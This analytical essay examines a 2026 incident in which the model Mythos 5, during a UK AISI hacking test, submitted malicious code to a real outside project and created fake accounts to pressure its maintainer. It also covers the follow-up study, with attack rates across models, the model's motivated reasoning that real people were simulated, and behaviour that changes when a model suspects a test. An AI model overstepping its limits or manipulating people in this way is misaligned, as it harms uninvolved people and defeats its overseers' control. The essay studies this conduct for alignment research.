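The intention was much clearer in a July 2026 incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its tests at the time, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

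AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given", but doesn't specify whose intention counts. Anthropic built the model and AISI set the exercise. The constitution may not fully cover Mythos 5, since Anthropic's example of a general-release model is Fable 5. This matters little for the verdict, because neither organization wanted an attack on a stranger and both would have said so beforehand.

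However, the written limits did not name the maintainer. The exercise had a list of excluded targets, but no such list could include every uninvolved person. Like Gopher's instruction, the list relied on the model to understand its purpose.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes on AISI's behalf. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer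 and the scope of the exercise.

With about four or more insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 insertions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

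Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which an attack on an outsider was possible but out of scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

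| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
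| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it was unable to. In CoinRun, a lack of skill makes an agent look worse by the designers' standard, but here it can make a model look better. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why GPT-5.5's more capable successors had higher attack rates.

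### Whether the distinction fits

In the procedure's terms, the intended goal was to solve the challenge within its limits. The obvious rival goal, to solve it by any means that works, explains much of what Mythos 5 did. The model planned over many steps, attacked when it could, and usually stopped because of practical obstacles.

One could argue that the model had the right goal but a false belief. During the incident, it described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had believed this for good reasons, its error would have been perceptual, like that of an agent that wants the coin but mistakes the wall for it. Anthropic has described separate incidents in which this defense is stronger, because the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

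The excuse is much weaker in AISI's case. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. In 90% of its responses, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If poor reasoning alone had caused these mistakes, some should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

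Asking the model directly resembles the proposed test of probing a CoinRun network for the coin's position. The answers show that the model could work out from its summary that an attack would do harm, so it didn't fail simply because it couldn't recognize the harm. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable if a little tuning or a changed prompt brings out the skill, so under their definition this evidence favours a goal failure rather than a capability failure.

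But asking a model a question also draws its attention to the issue. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered a fact that it would have recognized if asked. The transcripts cannot show whether a model that fails to consider harm lacks skill or concern.

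The 25 runs with the added prohibition count against the simplest version of the rival goal. A model whose only goal was to finish the challenge by any available route should have ignored the prohibition, but in 22 runs the model tested did not continue the attack. The explicit instruction made a large difference to how often it attacked, whereas sixteen statements of fact had made none. "Solve the challenge by any route not expressly forbidden" fits better, although it doesn't fit the other three runs. As with the Monster Gridworld agents, the best description lies between the intended goal and the proxy, and it could be written only after someone had seen the behaviour.

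The distinction between goals and capabilities still helps here, because it separates Opus 5.5's restraint from GPT-5.5's inability. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model's judgment of the facts seems biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task. Mythos 5 apparently assessed evidence better when nothing in the task depended on the answer. Assessing evidence is a skill, so a test that scores skill and goal separately will misdescribe a model whose goal distorts that skill.

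Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have generalized well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Shah and colleagues' framework allows for this because it attributes goals to a model in a particular setting. The kind of task would then act much like the labels A and B, and the model would follow one policy when answering questions about an attack and another when carrying out the work. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that Mythos 5 contains such separate policies.

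A similar ambiguity affects the better results of newer models. Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack, but the recent Anthropic models also reasoned much more often that they might be in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of samples. "Respect the limits" and "respect the limits during alignment tests" call for the same behaviour whenever a model recognizes a scenario as a test, so such scenarios can't distinguish between them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra presents the reverse problem. In 89% of its runs, it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true in the simulator, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to a real target.

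Scoring is also less direct than in CoinRun, where a program can check whether a character has touched a coin. In AISI's experiments, the language model Opus 5 classified the responses and simulated the environment, and it was also one of the models under test. This probably matters little for flagrant acts such as delivering malicious code. It matters more for judging whether reasoning "considers" harm or "states" that a target is simulated, because the written criterion leaves room for interpretation.

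Even if the failure was one of goals, it may not have been goal misgeneralization. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. If Anthropic's training gave high scores to solutions that overstepped their limits, the feedback was misspecified, and Mythos 5 learned what it was rewarded for. If such solutions never came up in training, or never earned a reward, the feedback was correct but underspecified. AISI did not have the training details that would show which happened.
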